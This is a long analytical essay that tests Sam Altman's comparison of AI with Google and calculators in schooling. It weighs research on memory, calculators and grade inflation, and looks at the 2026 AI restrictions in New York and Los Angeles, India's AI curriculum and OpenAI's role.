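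4. AI is the same kind of tool as Google.
5. So the fear of AI will pass too, and students will again lose little of value.

Altman told the story about teachers as a memory of his own schooldays. He most plainly described AI as the same kind of tool in July 2025 on Theo Von's podcast, where he grouped it with Google and the calculator and called it "just a new tool that exists in the tool chain" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Stanford dropout Sam Altman says college is 'not working great'*). His argument assumes that students lost little of value, though he never says so in the remarks that Business Today quotes from New Delhi. Teachers could have come to accept Google even if it had harmed their students, since people get used to harm.

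### Did the fear pass?

Altman's memory is plausible. He was 13 when Google started in September 1998, which fits his account of being in junior high school. But hardly any teachers had heard of Google that autumn, so he may be remembering a more general fear of the internet.

The fear also took longer to fade than "the next few years". In 2011, a study of Google and memory set off a public argument. Some people thought it sensible to free the mind from trivia, while others worried that brains would atrophy without the discipline of memorising. The Hechinger Report describes this as a replay of an argument that had occupied Socrates and Einstein.

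Schools sometimes accept a technology and later reverse course. Stout (2026) writes in *In an AI-dominated world, schools must focus on real intelligence* that Sweden spent years putting screens in classrooms and is now taking them out, partly because reading scores fell. Stout runs a school with a classical curriculum, so he has a stake in the older methods. Sweden's reversal doesn't prove that screens caused the fall, but it shows that teachers' acceptance of a tool for a time is weak evidence that the tool is harmless.

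Altman also leaves out how schools adapted. They let calculators and search engines into lessons but went on testing what students could do without them. In England, students sit three maths papers for the GCSE, the exam that most take at 16, and they still cannot use a calculator in one of them. Hardly any school exam lets students search the internet. This suggests that schools accepted these tools with more limits than Altman implies, and he admits that schools have not yet changed for AI.

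### What Google did to memory

*Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments. In one, people who typed trivia into a computer later remembered less of it if they expected the computer to save it than if they expected the computer to erase it. People were also better at remembering where to find information than at remembering the information itself. McGill University's account of the research compares this to a husband who relies on his wife to remember a friend's birthday, an arrangement psychologists call transactive memory.

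Another experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered difficult trivia questions, then named the colours of words on a screen. People name the colour more slowly when a word's meaning distracts them, and the participants were slower with words related to the internet. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who don't know an answer automatically think of looking it up.

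That result has held up badly. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*, including the colour-naming one. They found a difference in the same direction as the original, but it was too small to rule out chance. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, reports a p-value of 0.45 for the team's two rounds of data combined, so a difference at least as large would turn up about 45% of the time even if the effect did not exist.

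The failed replication is not quite conclusive. Sparrow and colleagues had not answered the replication team's requests for their materials, and Sparrow later objected to the design. Hesselmann (2020) tried again in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* but could not settle the matter.

In the failed replications, Camerer's team timed people naming colours, although The Hechinger Report describes the replications as memory experiments. The team did not test the finding that matters more for schools, that people remember less of what they expect to look up. That finding agrees with the copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, in which people who offloaded more remembered less. Both findings come from laboratory tasks. They show that people put less effort into remembering what a computer will keep for them, but not that Google has weakened anyone's memory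 in general.

So Altman is probably right that students lost little when they stopped memorising some facts. Even Stout, who is deeply worried about AI, is happy for students to use it to check a date. But students can only look up what they know to be missing, so they still need to know enough history to notice a gap. A student who doesn't know that Napoleon came after the French Revolution can find both dates in seconds, but may write a whole essay without suspecting that they matter.

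No worldwide trial has compared schools with and without Google. PISA scores were falling for years before ChatGPT was released. That doesn't show that search engines caused the decline, but it makes it hard to be confident that the internet didn't harm schooling.

### Calculators

The evidence on calculators is much better, and it mostly supports Altman. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 research reports on calculators in schools. Students who used them alongside ordinary maths teaching generally became better at pencil-and-paper maths, both in routine exercises and in solving problems. The exception was grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students.

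Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies of calculator use. Students' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered students' skills.

A test taken with a calculator measures assisted performance, so tests taken without one are better evidence about learning. On those tests, calculator use did little harm and perhaps some good, so any prediction that calculators would destroy arithmetic was wrong.

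The students in Hembree and Dessart's review, though, had calculators in addition to traditional teaching, so they were still learning the methods by hand. The grade 4 result may be a fluke, since the grades on either side showed no harm and Ellington's review did not confirm it. But it could also be real, because many nine-year-olds are still learning to multiply and divide on paper, and a calculator does that work for them, whereas a 16-year-old studying trigonometry uses it only for arithmetic that the lesson isn't meant to teach.

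In the Turkish trial, students who had practised with a general-purpose chatbot scored 17% lower without it than students who had practised without AI. Those who had practised with an AI tutor scored about the same as the students without AI. Practising with a calculator should not lower later scores, so the calculator is a fair comparison for a chatbot that withholds answers but a poor one for ChatGPT as most students in that trial used it.

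### Material to work on and finished work

Suppose a girl in 2005 has to write an essay on why the French Revolution began. Google gives her a list of pages, which saves her a trip to the library. She still has to choose a few, read them, notice that one gives bread prices as the cause and another the king's debts, decide which she believes, and write the essay. A chatbot can do all of that for a student today.

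Calculators also leave part of the work to the student. If a word problem asks how many 14-seat minibuses a school needs for 230 pupils, a student with a calculator still has to realise that it calls for division and that 16.4 minibuses means 17. A chatbot can be given the whole question and returns 17. Records from the maths platform ALEKS fit this difference well. Pocket calculators had been around for decades, but students only began to spend less and less time on word problems after ChatGPT appeared.

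The contrast is imperfect, because some students in 2005 copied essays from websites. But they had to find one that fitted the question, and a teacher could often catch them by searching for a sentence from it. A chatbot writes a new essay for each student, on the title the teacher set. The two tools are also becoming more alike, because Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results.

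Nataliya Kosmyna, a researcher at MIT, had people write essays with AI, with Google or with no help. Those with AI did worse over time than both other groups, according to The Next Web. The study was preliminary, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Altman's argument depends on this comparison, and the result goes against him.

Another difference, according to The Next Web, is that chatbots can take over a wider range of skills. People who left arithmetic to calculators or route-finding to satnavs could still get plenty of practice at thinking. A chatbot can read, write, reason and decide, so a student who relies on it in every subject may have none left in which to practise thinking. This may be why the Chinese students lost marks in politics and geography as well as in maths.

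Altman's comparison holds for students who use a chatbot as they would use Google, to find something out before doing the work themselves. A chatbot may even help them more than Google does, because it can explain a point again in simpler words, though PISA shows little sign of such an advantage. The comparison fails for students who have the chatbot do the assignment. Google couldn't do that, so its history is no reassurance about them.

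### If AI is always available

Even if children who use chatbots learn less, it might not matter. Most of the evidence of harm comes from exams that ban AI, and a child who is ten today will probably never have a job that bans it. Nobody judges an accountant by how well she adds without a spreadsheet. On this view, the Chinese students' improved homework is a better guide to their future than their lower exam scores, because the homework shows what they can do with the tools they will have.

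Altman often makes similar remarks. In September 2026 he said that refusing AI would be about as bad a mistake for a country as refusing electricity would have been a century ago, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'*, which quotes a CNBC report. In New Delhi, he said that the way he had learned to write software was now "effectively completely irrelevant", according to Stellar Moments. The same summary lists the skills he expected to keep their value, none of which is a school subject: fluency with AI, resilience, adaptability and working out what people want.

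The possibility that AI will be unavailable one day is a weak answer. Services do fail, but few people learn to farm in case supermarkets close. There are three better answers.

#### Checking an answer takes knowledge

A person who knows nothing about a subject can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Students in the Turkish trial copied the chatbot's mistakes onto their worksheets.

But that was in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. They are also better than most people at finding the mistakes that remain, so a 15-year-old who disagrees with a chatbot about algebra will nearly always be wrong. Altman said in New Delhi that AI had gone from "doing okay at high school math" to research-level mathematics, and it has improved since.

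On a podcast in January 2025, Altman pointed to chess as a game in which people working with AI had beaten AI alone (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter*). That was true for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. If the same happens with schoolwork, telling students to learn a skill so that they can check AI's work will be poor advice.

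Part of the reply still holds. AI can give a correct answer to the wrong question, and noticing this takes some understanding. Suppose a student wants to know what a typical family in a town earns, but asks for the average income, and one resident is a billionaire. The chatbot may calculate the average correctly. A good one may also mention the billionaire, but the student has to understand why that matters. Similarly, a voter who can't follow an argument about taxes has to trust the conclusion given by a product that a company built and can change.

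#### Experts get more out of AI than novices

An and colleagues argue that AI's answers are more useful to people who already know the subject. This is consistent with the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where stronger students gained more. If they are right, a child who learns little at school would also be worse at using the AI meant to make up for that.

Altman's own examples support this reply, perhaps more than he intends. He told Adam Grant, the host of the January 2025 podcast, that "figuring out what questions to ask" would matter more than figuring out the answer. But good questions usually come from people who already know a lot. In an interview with Axios, Altman praised the "idea guy", a would-be founder with a plan and no technical skill, who can now get AI to build it. One man he had met used AI to write software for "this tiny corner of this tiny industry" and sold it to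 50 customers for about $500 a month. The man presumably knew that corner very well, even if he couldn't have written the software himself. Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* also suggests that few people are in his position, reporting that AI transforms work for only "a very small percentage".

However, the gap between experts and novices may not last. A chatbot can ask a beginner what they are trying to do, explain the terms and suggest the question they should have asked. As models get better at this, users should need less expertise to get a good result. The evidence from Nigeria and Sierra Leone is also about who learns more with AI, which isn't quite the same as who gets more done with it.

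#### Thinking has value of its own

People still play chess even though they can't beat a phone. Similarly, a person may want to understand the world, form their own opinions and follow a difficult book, even if a machine could do these things better. Unlike the other two replies, this one doesn't get weaker as AI improves, because it doesn't depend on people thinking better than AI.

In May 2026, Altman gave a good example of a skill that still matters when he said he writes in order to think. If writing is how a person finds out what they believe, having AI write the essay defeats the purpose, however good the essay is. A school essay on the French Revolution has no other purpose, since the teacher doesn't need another account of it.

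This reply leaves open which kinds of thinking schools should insist on. Reciting long poems from memory has value too, and most schools gave it up without much regret. A teenager could reasonably say that she gets all the thinking she wants from designing games with AI, and that factorising quadratics adds nothing to her life. The pleasure of thinking isn't enough to justify making every child do a particular kind of thinking for years.

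The case for caution is stronger because the choice is hard to reverse. Adults who learned to read closely and reason at school can hand as much of that work to AI as they like, but it's hard to stop relying on AI at 30 without ever having learned those skills. Nobody knows which skills will matter in 2045, and a ten-year-old is in no position to gamble on the answer. Caution also seems to sacrifice fairly little. In the Chinese county, AI saved students less than three hours a week.

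So the objection holds for some skills. Schools can probably drop long division on paper, or at least spend less time on it, and Altman may be right about writing code by hand. The objection is much weaker for reading, reasoning, a feel for numbers and a broad knowledge of the world, because people use these to decide what to ask AI and what to do with the answer. Exams without AI test some of both kinds of skill, so a lower mark overstates what a child has lost for practical purposes. But a 27% fall in social science marks is too large to come only from not knowing dates that anyone could look up.

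### Do Altman's statements fit together?

Altman predicted in New Delhi that children growing up with AI will do things nobody can do today. In September 2026, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, he said, "A kid growing up today will never be smarter than AI." International Business Times UK reported the backlash. He had said the same about his own child in January 2025, before the child was born, and asked, "who really cares?" He repeated the statement that summer, as *OpenAI CEO says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* (Freedman, 2025) and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

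The two predictions are compatible because one compares a child to AI itself, while the other compares a child who has AI to adults who grew up without it. Similarly, a crane driver can lift more than any weightlifter but is still weaker than the crane. In the terms used for the trials, Altman was predicting better assisted performance, which leaves open whether the child will learn more. Children could therefore outdo every earlier generation and still be "dumber" than their parents in the sense that worries teachers.

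Altman's alarm at the student who expected ChatGPT to do his job is harder to reconcile with his other remarks. If AI is smarter than everyone and always available, the student seems to have drawn a fair conclusion. Altman can reply that employers will simply use ChatGPT unless workers contribute something of their own. He has suggested good questions, ideas, an understanding of customers, and a kind of judgment "that AI seems to really deeply struggle with", as The Next Web quotes him. That makes his position consistent but dependent on AI staying weak at something. In September he told Axios that anyone starting a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", which would leave the student little to add.

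His views on writing, or at least his emphasis, have shifted. At Harvard in May 2024, he dismissed the idea that the humanities should be an exception because expressing ideas is central to them. According to the Harvard Gazette, he argued that writing papers "the old-fashioned way" had no future. Two years later he described writing as his own way of thinking. He could hold both views by separating writing to work out ideas from writing to communicate them. An executive can give the second kind to AI after doing the first. Students usually do both in the same essay, so a school that followed his 2024 advice would take away the practice he values in his own life.

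The Google comparison fits worst of all. In the summer of 2026, asked on another podcast what worried him most about AI's future, Altman named "cognitive atrophy" and wondered how people would keep "stretching our brains". He would have little reason to give that answer if he thought AI was just one more tool after Google and the calculator. Neither has been shown to cause a general decline in thinking, and if AI were the same kind of tool, he could expect the same result. He seems to believe, at least some of the time, that AI is different.

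## How schools teach and test

In New Delhi, Altman said schools would have to find new ways to teach and test, and his Google story implied that they would do so within a few years. By May 2026 he was less sure, and told a Stanford University class, CS153, that he was worried. He said that he had expected education to have changed by then and that he had been wrong.

If schools haven't changed, then by the reasoning he gave in February, some children are already falling behind.

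Fortune (2026) published a survey of 303 school staff in Wisconsin and 132 elsewhere in the United States, which ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Many schools were still deciding whether students could use AI for coursework at all, and cheating and plagiarism were common worries. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but the findings fit what Altman told the Stanford class.

### What a homework mark used to show

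Homework used to give students practice and show teachers who had understood the lesson. A page of correctly solved simultaneous equations was a fairly good sign that the student could solve them, because although some students got help, most had to do most of the work themselves. Now a student can get the answers from AI on a phone, so the same page may not show what the student can do. Teachers also lose the wrong answers that used to show them what the class needed to go over again.

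Casey Cuny, who has taught English for 23 years, told Fortune (2025) that cheating was the worst he had seen in his career. "Anything you send home, you have to assume is being AI'ed," he said.

The best measurement of the problem comes from a large public university in Texas. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed 507,076 grades from 319 courses there between 2018 and 2025. Texas law requires public universities to post their syllabuses online, so Chirikov could see what work each course required in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. He then used difference-in-differences to compare grade changes in courses that had a lot of writing and coding with those in courses that had little.

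After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. In the average course, these tasks made up 24% of the total, which implies a rise of about 3 points. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* gives 13 points as the rise in "AI exposed" courses generally, which could easily lead readers to think the typical course changed far more than it did.

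### Did the rise come from homework?

The rise in As probably came from students using AI on homework, though Chirikov could not check this directly because he had only final grades, not separate marks for homework and exams. Instead, he split the courses by how much homework counted towards the grade. In writing and coding courses where it counted for less than the median of 30%, the share of As rose by under 2 points, which could easily be chance. Where it counted for more, the rise was 16 points larger. If AI had taught students to write and code better, or if stronger students had moved into these courses, grades should have gone up in the exam-heavy courses too.

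The estimate for the exam-heavy courses is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 10 points. Teachers who rely on homework may also differ from those who don't, for example by marking more generously, but grades in the two kinds of course had moved together before ChatGPT. Courses with many oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student, saw no unusual rise. Chirikov also cites Hausman and colleagues (2025), who found that AI raised grades at an Israeli university in courses that students could complete at home.

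AI mostly turned A-minuses and B-pluses into As, while the share of Ds and Fs hardly changed. Employers can therefore still tell from grades in these courses which students failed, but have a harder time telling excellent students from good ones.

This shows that the Texas students' grades became worse evidence of what they had learned, not that they learned less. In the Chinese county, where researchers did have both homework and exam scores, homework scores rose while exam scores fell.

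### Supervised exams and oral exams

The obvious fix is to grade only work that students do under a teacher's supervision. Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025) reported that many schools would have students write more in class. Chirikov's results suggest that this protects grades, since they barely changed in courses that relied on supervised work.

Assessing students in class takes up lesson time, and some kinds of work don't fit in a lesson. A 50-minute essay can't show whether a student can research a question for two weeks, change her mind halfway through and rewrite the whole essay. It also favours students who write fast and stay calm.

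A bigger problem is that exams can make marks accurate again without restoring the learning students lose when they rely on AI. In the Chinese county, most of the longer-term AI users rushed their homework despite monthly tests and decisive entrance exams. If those stakes didn't keep them practising, a few extra tests probably won't keep American students practising.

Oral exams are harder to fake. A teacher who asks a student why the third paragraph of her essay comes before the fourth will usually find out in a minute or two whether she wrote it. But a teacher with five classes of 30 would need 25 hours, about a week of lessons, to give every student ten minutes. Oral exams are also hard to mark consistently, and they put shy students and those working in a second language at a disadvantage. Questioning a few students about each assignment, chosen at random, would take less time and still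 give everyone a reason to understand what they hand in.

No trial seems to have tested whether students learn more when their school switches to supervised or oral exams. The main argument for these exams is that unsupervised work no longer measures what students know.

### Making homework count for less

If homework doesn't count toward a grade, students gain only free time by handing in a chatbot's perfect answers, so teachers might start seeing students' own mistakes again.

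Unfortunately, many students want a free evening. Some will copy ungraded homework to avoid an argument about not doing it, and others won't do it at all. Both groups lose the practice, which is the more valuable of homework's two purposes.

It might be better to grade a short quiz in the next lesson instead of the homework, and to include a slightly changed version of one homework problem. The quiz would be easy for students who did the problems but not for those who pasted them into ChatGPT. It would also make students recall the method, which the experiments on retrieval practice suggest is worth doing anyway. It would take a few minutes of each lesson and add some marking. Schools could also move more of the practice into lessons, where a teacher can see who is stuck, but they would have to cut something else to make time.

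### Tracking how students work

Some teachers have tried to judge how students work because they can now learn so little from the finished product. One teacher, writing in Education Week (2025), required access to the editing history of students' documents. The students caught on and began typing out AI's answers by hand. Their editing histories usually showed a response written in a single sitting of 15 to 30 minutes with no significant revisions, unlike the way people normally write. The teacher still didn't think this was enough to hold a student accountable for cheating.

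Time records have the same weakness. They worked well for the researchers in China, who were studying what thousands of students had already done. But if a school announced that homework must take at least 50 minutes, a student could leave the page open and watch a film. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that software in Los Angeles can already record students' use of each app on school devices to the second, and that parents will be able to see the results. Such records could give a teacher reason to ask a student how the work went, but they prove little, and they require schools to monitor children closely.

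Punishing students for misusing AI also depends on proof. In Manassas City, Virginia, school board member Sara Brescia proposed adding AI misuse to the code of conduct, with penalties up to expulsion. The other members voted the proposal down in July 2026, according to Route Fifty's *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026). One of them, Lisa Stevens, worried about the extra burden on teachers.

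### Assignments that use AI, and lessons about it

A teacher can also require AI and mark what the student does with it. The class might ask a chatbot why the French Revolution began, then write about what its answer left out. Students then use AI openly and get practice in judging its answers. OpenAI's Raghav Gupta told The Straits Times that people will add value through judgment when "AI gives you three options".

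Students can get around this exercise by asking a second chatbot to criticise the first. They also need to know something about the Revolution before they can notice what is missing, so the exercise probably suits a 17-year-old better than an 11-year-old. Students who pay for better AI may also hand in better work. Assignments like this make most sense when using AI is part of the lesson, because students learning to build an argument still have to build one themselves.

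Lessons in judging AI's answers are inexpensive, and few people object to them. The evidence for them is weak, since PISA found that students who had practised judging AI's answers in class scored no higher once it accounted for their backgrounds. The lessons also don't solve the problem of students copying answers, since even a student who is very good at spotting AI's mistakes gets no practice in algebra from copying a correct solution.

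### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States both restricted students' use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images on request. The terms differ a good deal:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students barred | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to 8th grade | About 378,000, in every grade |
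| What the rule covers | School software in which students use generative AI themselves | Generative AI on district devices and accounts |
| High schools | Five pilots, for at most 50,000 students | Same ban as other grades |
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | Policy report in April 2027 | Recommendations to the board by the end of the school year |

New York makes exceptions for assistive technology and for students learning English, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In small high-school pilots, students can use Quill, a reading and writing tool, for 15 minutes a week and Edia, a maths tool, for 20. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* adds that Edia is for practice in class, "never homework". All high-school students must take two 45-minute lessons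 on how AI works and when to use it. Teachers may still use AI for planning lessons, but not for grading.

Before the new ban, Los Angeles students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had taken a course in digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reported. The ban surprised even members of the school board. Parents who had come to a meeting to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches to say thank you instead.

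Both districts have blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York a month later, but within a year both were moving towards allowing it, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In March 2026, New York proposed leaving most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". Teachers gradually calm down in Altman's Google story, whereas New York went from a ban to an embrace and back to a ban in under four years.

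### The case for a ban

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argues that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and that AI companies exist to make a profit while schools exist for their students. The evidence on desirable difficulties supports his first point, and the lack of research on younger children is a further reason for caution. By OpenAI's own rules, ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, as Gupta told The Straits Times, so the city and the company agree about that product for most of the children covered by New York's moratorium.

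A ban could also change what companies sell. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, and Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor, both expect this, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026). Jones hopes a pause will produce ideas for building safe products for schools. New York will switch off the AI features in about 38 other education products and drop any product whose AI can't be switched off. The district has about 900,000 students, so a company that loses its business has a strong reason to redesign its product.

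A year's pause probably costs American children little. In Tennessee, the nearest comparison, practice software with an AI tutor raised maths scores only slightly.

### The case against

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise and used to teach in New York, called the city's move a "knee-jerk reaction". He argues that richer children will learn to use AI at home while "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer". This worry is reasonable for skill with AI but less convincing for learning in general, because in PISA the students who used AI most came from richer homes and still did worse in science.

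Clancy objected that the screen-time limits after second grade are only recommendations, and that high-schoolers in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech". In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2026) also quotes Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parent Union, who called the policy "a political mess" because parents "were promised a voice" but heard about it afterwards. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that Chicago school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

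Victor Lee, who studies AI and education at Stanford, also raises a practical objection. He doubts that a district can switch generative AI off, because it is now part of search engines, slide software and translation tools. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, but a student can hardly avoid reading an answer already on the screen. Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to say that nobody should try to ban AI because it is everywhere. She has a point, because a district can block the tools that will write a whole essay without removing every AI-written sentence.

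The most serious objection to the bans is that they stop some of the most promising uses of AI and largely leave alone the most harmful one, which is doing homework with ordinary chatbots. Students in the Chinese county harmed their learning this way. Los Angeles can't stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own phones, and a 12-year-old in New York can still open ChatGPT at home. The best evidence of benefit comes from supervised lessons with an AI tutor, including the Sierra Leone trial in grades 7 and 8, which New York's rule would not allow. A ban may still keep a child from taking shortcuts if the child's only computer belongs to the school.

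The pause is therefore easy to defend for young children, but neither district should expect it to stop students from using AI to cheat on homework. It may also leave most other questions about AI in schools unanswered, because New York's pilots will go to high schools that apply and win approval, and those schools will already differ from the rest. If more schools apply than the city can take, it could choose among them by lottery and learn much more at little extra cost.

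### What India has done

India, by contrast, has made AI a school subject. In October 2026, the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which writes the national curriculum and textbooks, released an AI module for Classes 9 to 12. The module assumes no prior knowledge, according to Hindustan Times' *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12* (2026), and one of its five units covers why AI gets things wrong. The others cover AI in everyday life, how machines learn, privacy and responsible use, and modern AI tools.

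The module takes 20 hours, compared with an hour and a half for New York's two compulsory lessons. Two of India's leading technical universities, IIT Madras and IIT Jodhpur, helped develop it. Some of the exercises need no computer or internet access (Mehta, 2026, *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12*), which is important because many Indian schools have neither. Schools were also preparing for a new curriculum in AI and computational thinking from the Central Board of Secondary Education, a national exam board, according to *Supporting Teachers for the New CBSE AI & Computational Thinking Curriculum* (India Education Diary, 2026).

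A course about AI doesn't change how a history teacher sets or marks an essay, so it answers only part of Altman's call for new ways to teach and test. India may need new tests less urgently than Texas, because its public exams at the end of Classes 10 and 12 are mostly supervised written papers. But China has such exams too, and students there still copied their homework.

Some universities have gone much further. The Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, a leading business school, has given all its students, faculty and staff access to OpenAI's most advanced tools under a partnership announced in February 2026. Gupta, who described the scheme at an event in India, said Indian schools mostly worry about misuse, while universities have moved on to updating courses and preparing students for work. He also said students shouldn't treat ChatGPT as a way to get homework over with, according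 to the Free Press Journal.

Gupta is more worried about shortcuts than Altman's Google story would suggest. He told The Straits Times that a primary-school pupil who gets a calculator while learning multiplication will not learn to multiply. Altman cites the calculator as a tool that people worried about needlessly. For young children, Gupta's view may be closer to the evidence, since nine- and ten-year-olds were the one group that seemed to lose skills in the old calculator studies.

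OpenAI is also paying some attention to what students learn. IIT Madras agreed to run long-term studies of AI and learning with the company and to share the findings openly, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator, India-First Initiative; Partners with IIT Madras, Others*. The results would be more useful than another survey of student enthusiasm.

### Who should fix it?

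Altman gives schools the responsibility. OpenAI's other statements divide it among schools, parents and students. Gupta makes students responsible for treating ChatGPT as a tutor, with guidance from "the adults in the room". An OpenAI guide to AI literacy for teenagers gives educators the lead in guiding responsible use, with help from parents. OpenAI's back-to-school report, *Learning Never Stops* (2026), recommends that teachers guide schoolchildren's use of AI. The company has also accepted some responsibility itself. When it launched study mode in July 2025, it called for universities and technology firms to take a "holistic" approach to cheating, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking* (2025).

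Its critics think that share is far too small. Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, said technology companies had forced their way into children's lives with "big promises of benefits but little evidence to back them up". In Education Next's *Educators Must Adapt to AI, but They Need Help*, an educator agrees with Altman that teachers have to adapt and says that most colleagues already have. But the educator describes them as "barely keeping our heads above water" and expected more from a company worth $300 billion.

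Others point to how AI companies market to students. The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat* describes how OpenAI offered college students the paid version of ChatGPT for free with the line "Here to help you through finals". In India, OpenAI released a Teachers' Day film in which teachers catch suspiciously polished homework, and recommended study mode as the solution. Open Magazine's *Dear Student, Please Use Less ChatGPT* replied that OpenAI itself had "industrialised the shortcut".

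Altman's side can reasonably argue that only schools can set exams and only a teacher knows what a lesson is for. A request to explain the causes of the French Revolution could come from a student avoiding an essay, a student revising for a test, or an adult who has just read a novel about it. If ChatGPT refused all three, the student avoiding the essay could still get the answer from DeepSeek.

But this argument has limits, because OpenAI decides ChatGPT's default behavior, what it offers free to students, and how easy its study tools are to find. Its record on the last point is poor. *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, a post in the newsletter Cognitive Resonance, reports that the company removed study mode from the ordinary ChatGPT menu, so that students could reach it only by typing a slash in the web version. James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning, said in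 a debate that ChatGPT would instead detect when a student was studying and hold back the answer. Reliable detection would be better than a switch that few students use, and it would weaken the argument that the company can't tell a shortcut from an honest question.

The newsletter, which accuses OpenAI of "education malpractice", also complains that Donovan relied on unpublished company data when he argued that most students use ChatGPT to add to their own thinking. *Another death in the AI-in-education family* is hostile to OpenAI, but this complaint is fair. OpenAI could estimate how often teenagers ask for finished homework and how often for an explanation, and publish the totals without naming anyone. Schools can't find this out for themselves, and New York and Los Angeles are due to write their next rules by the summer of 2027.
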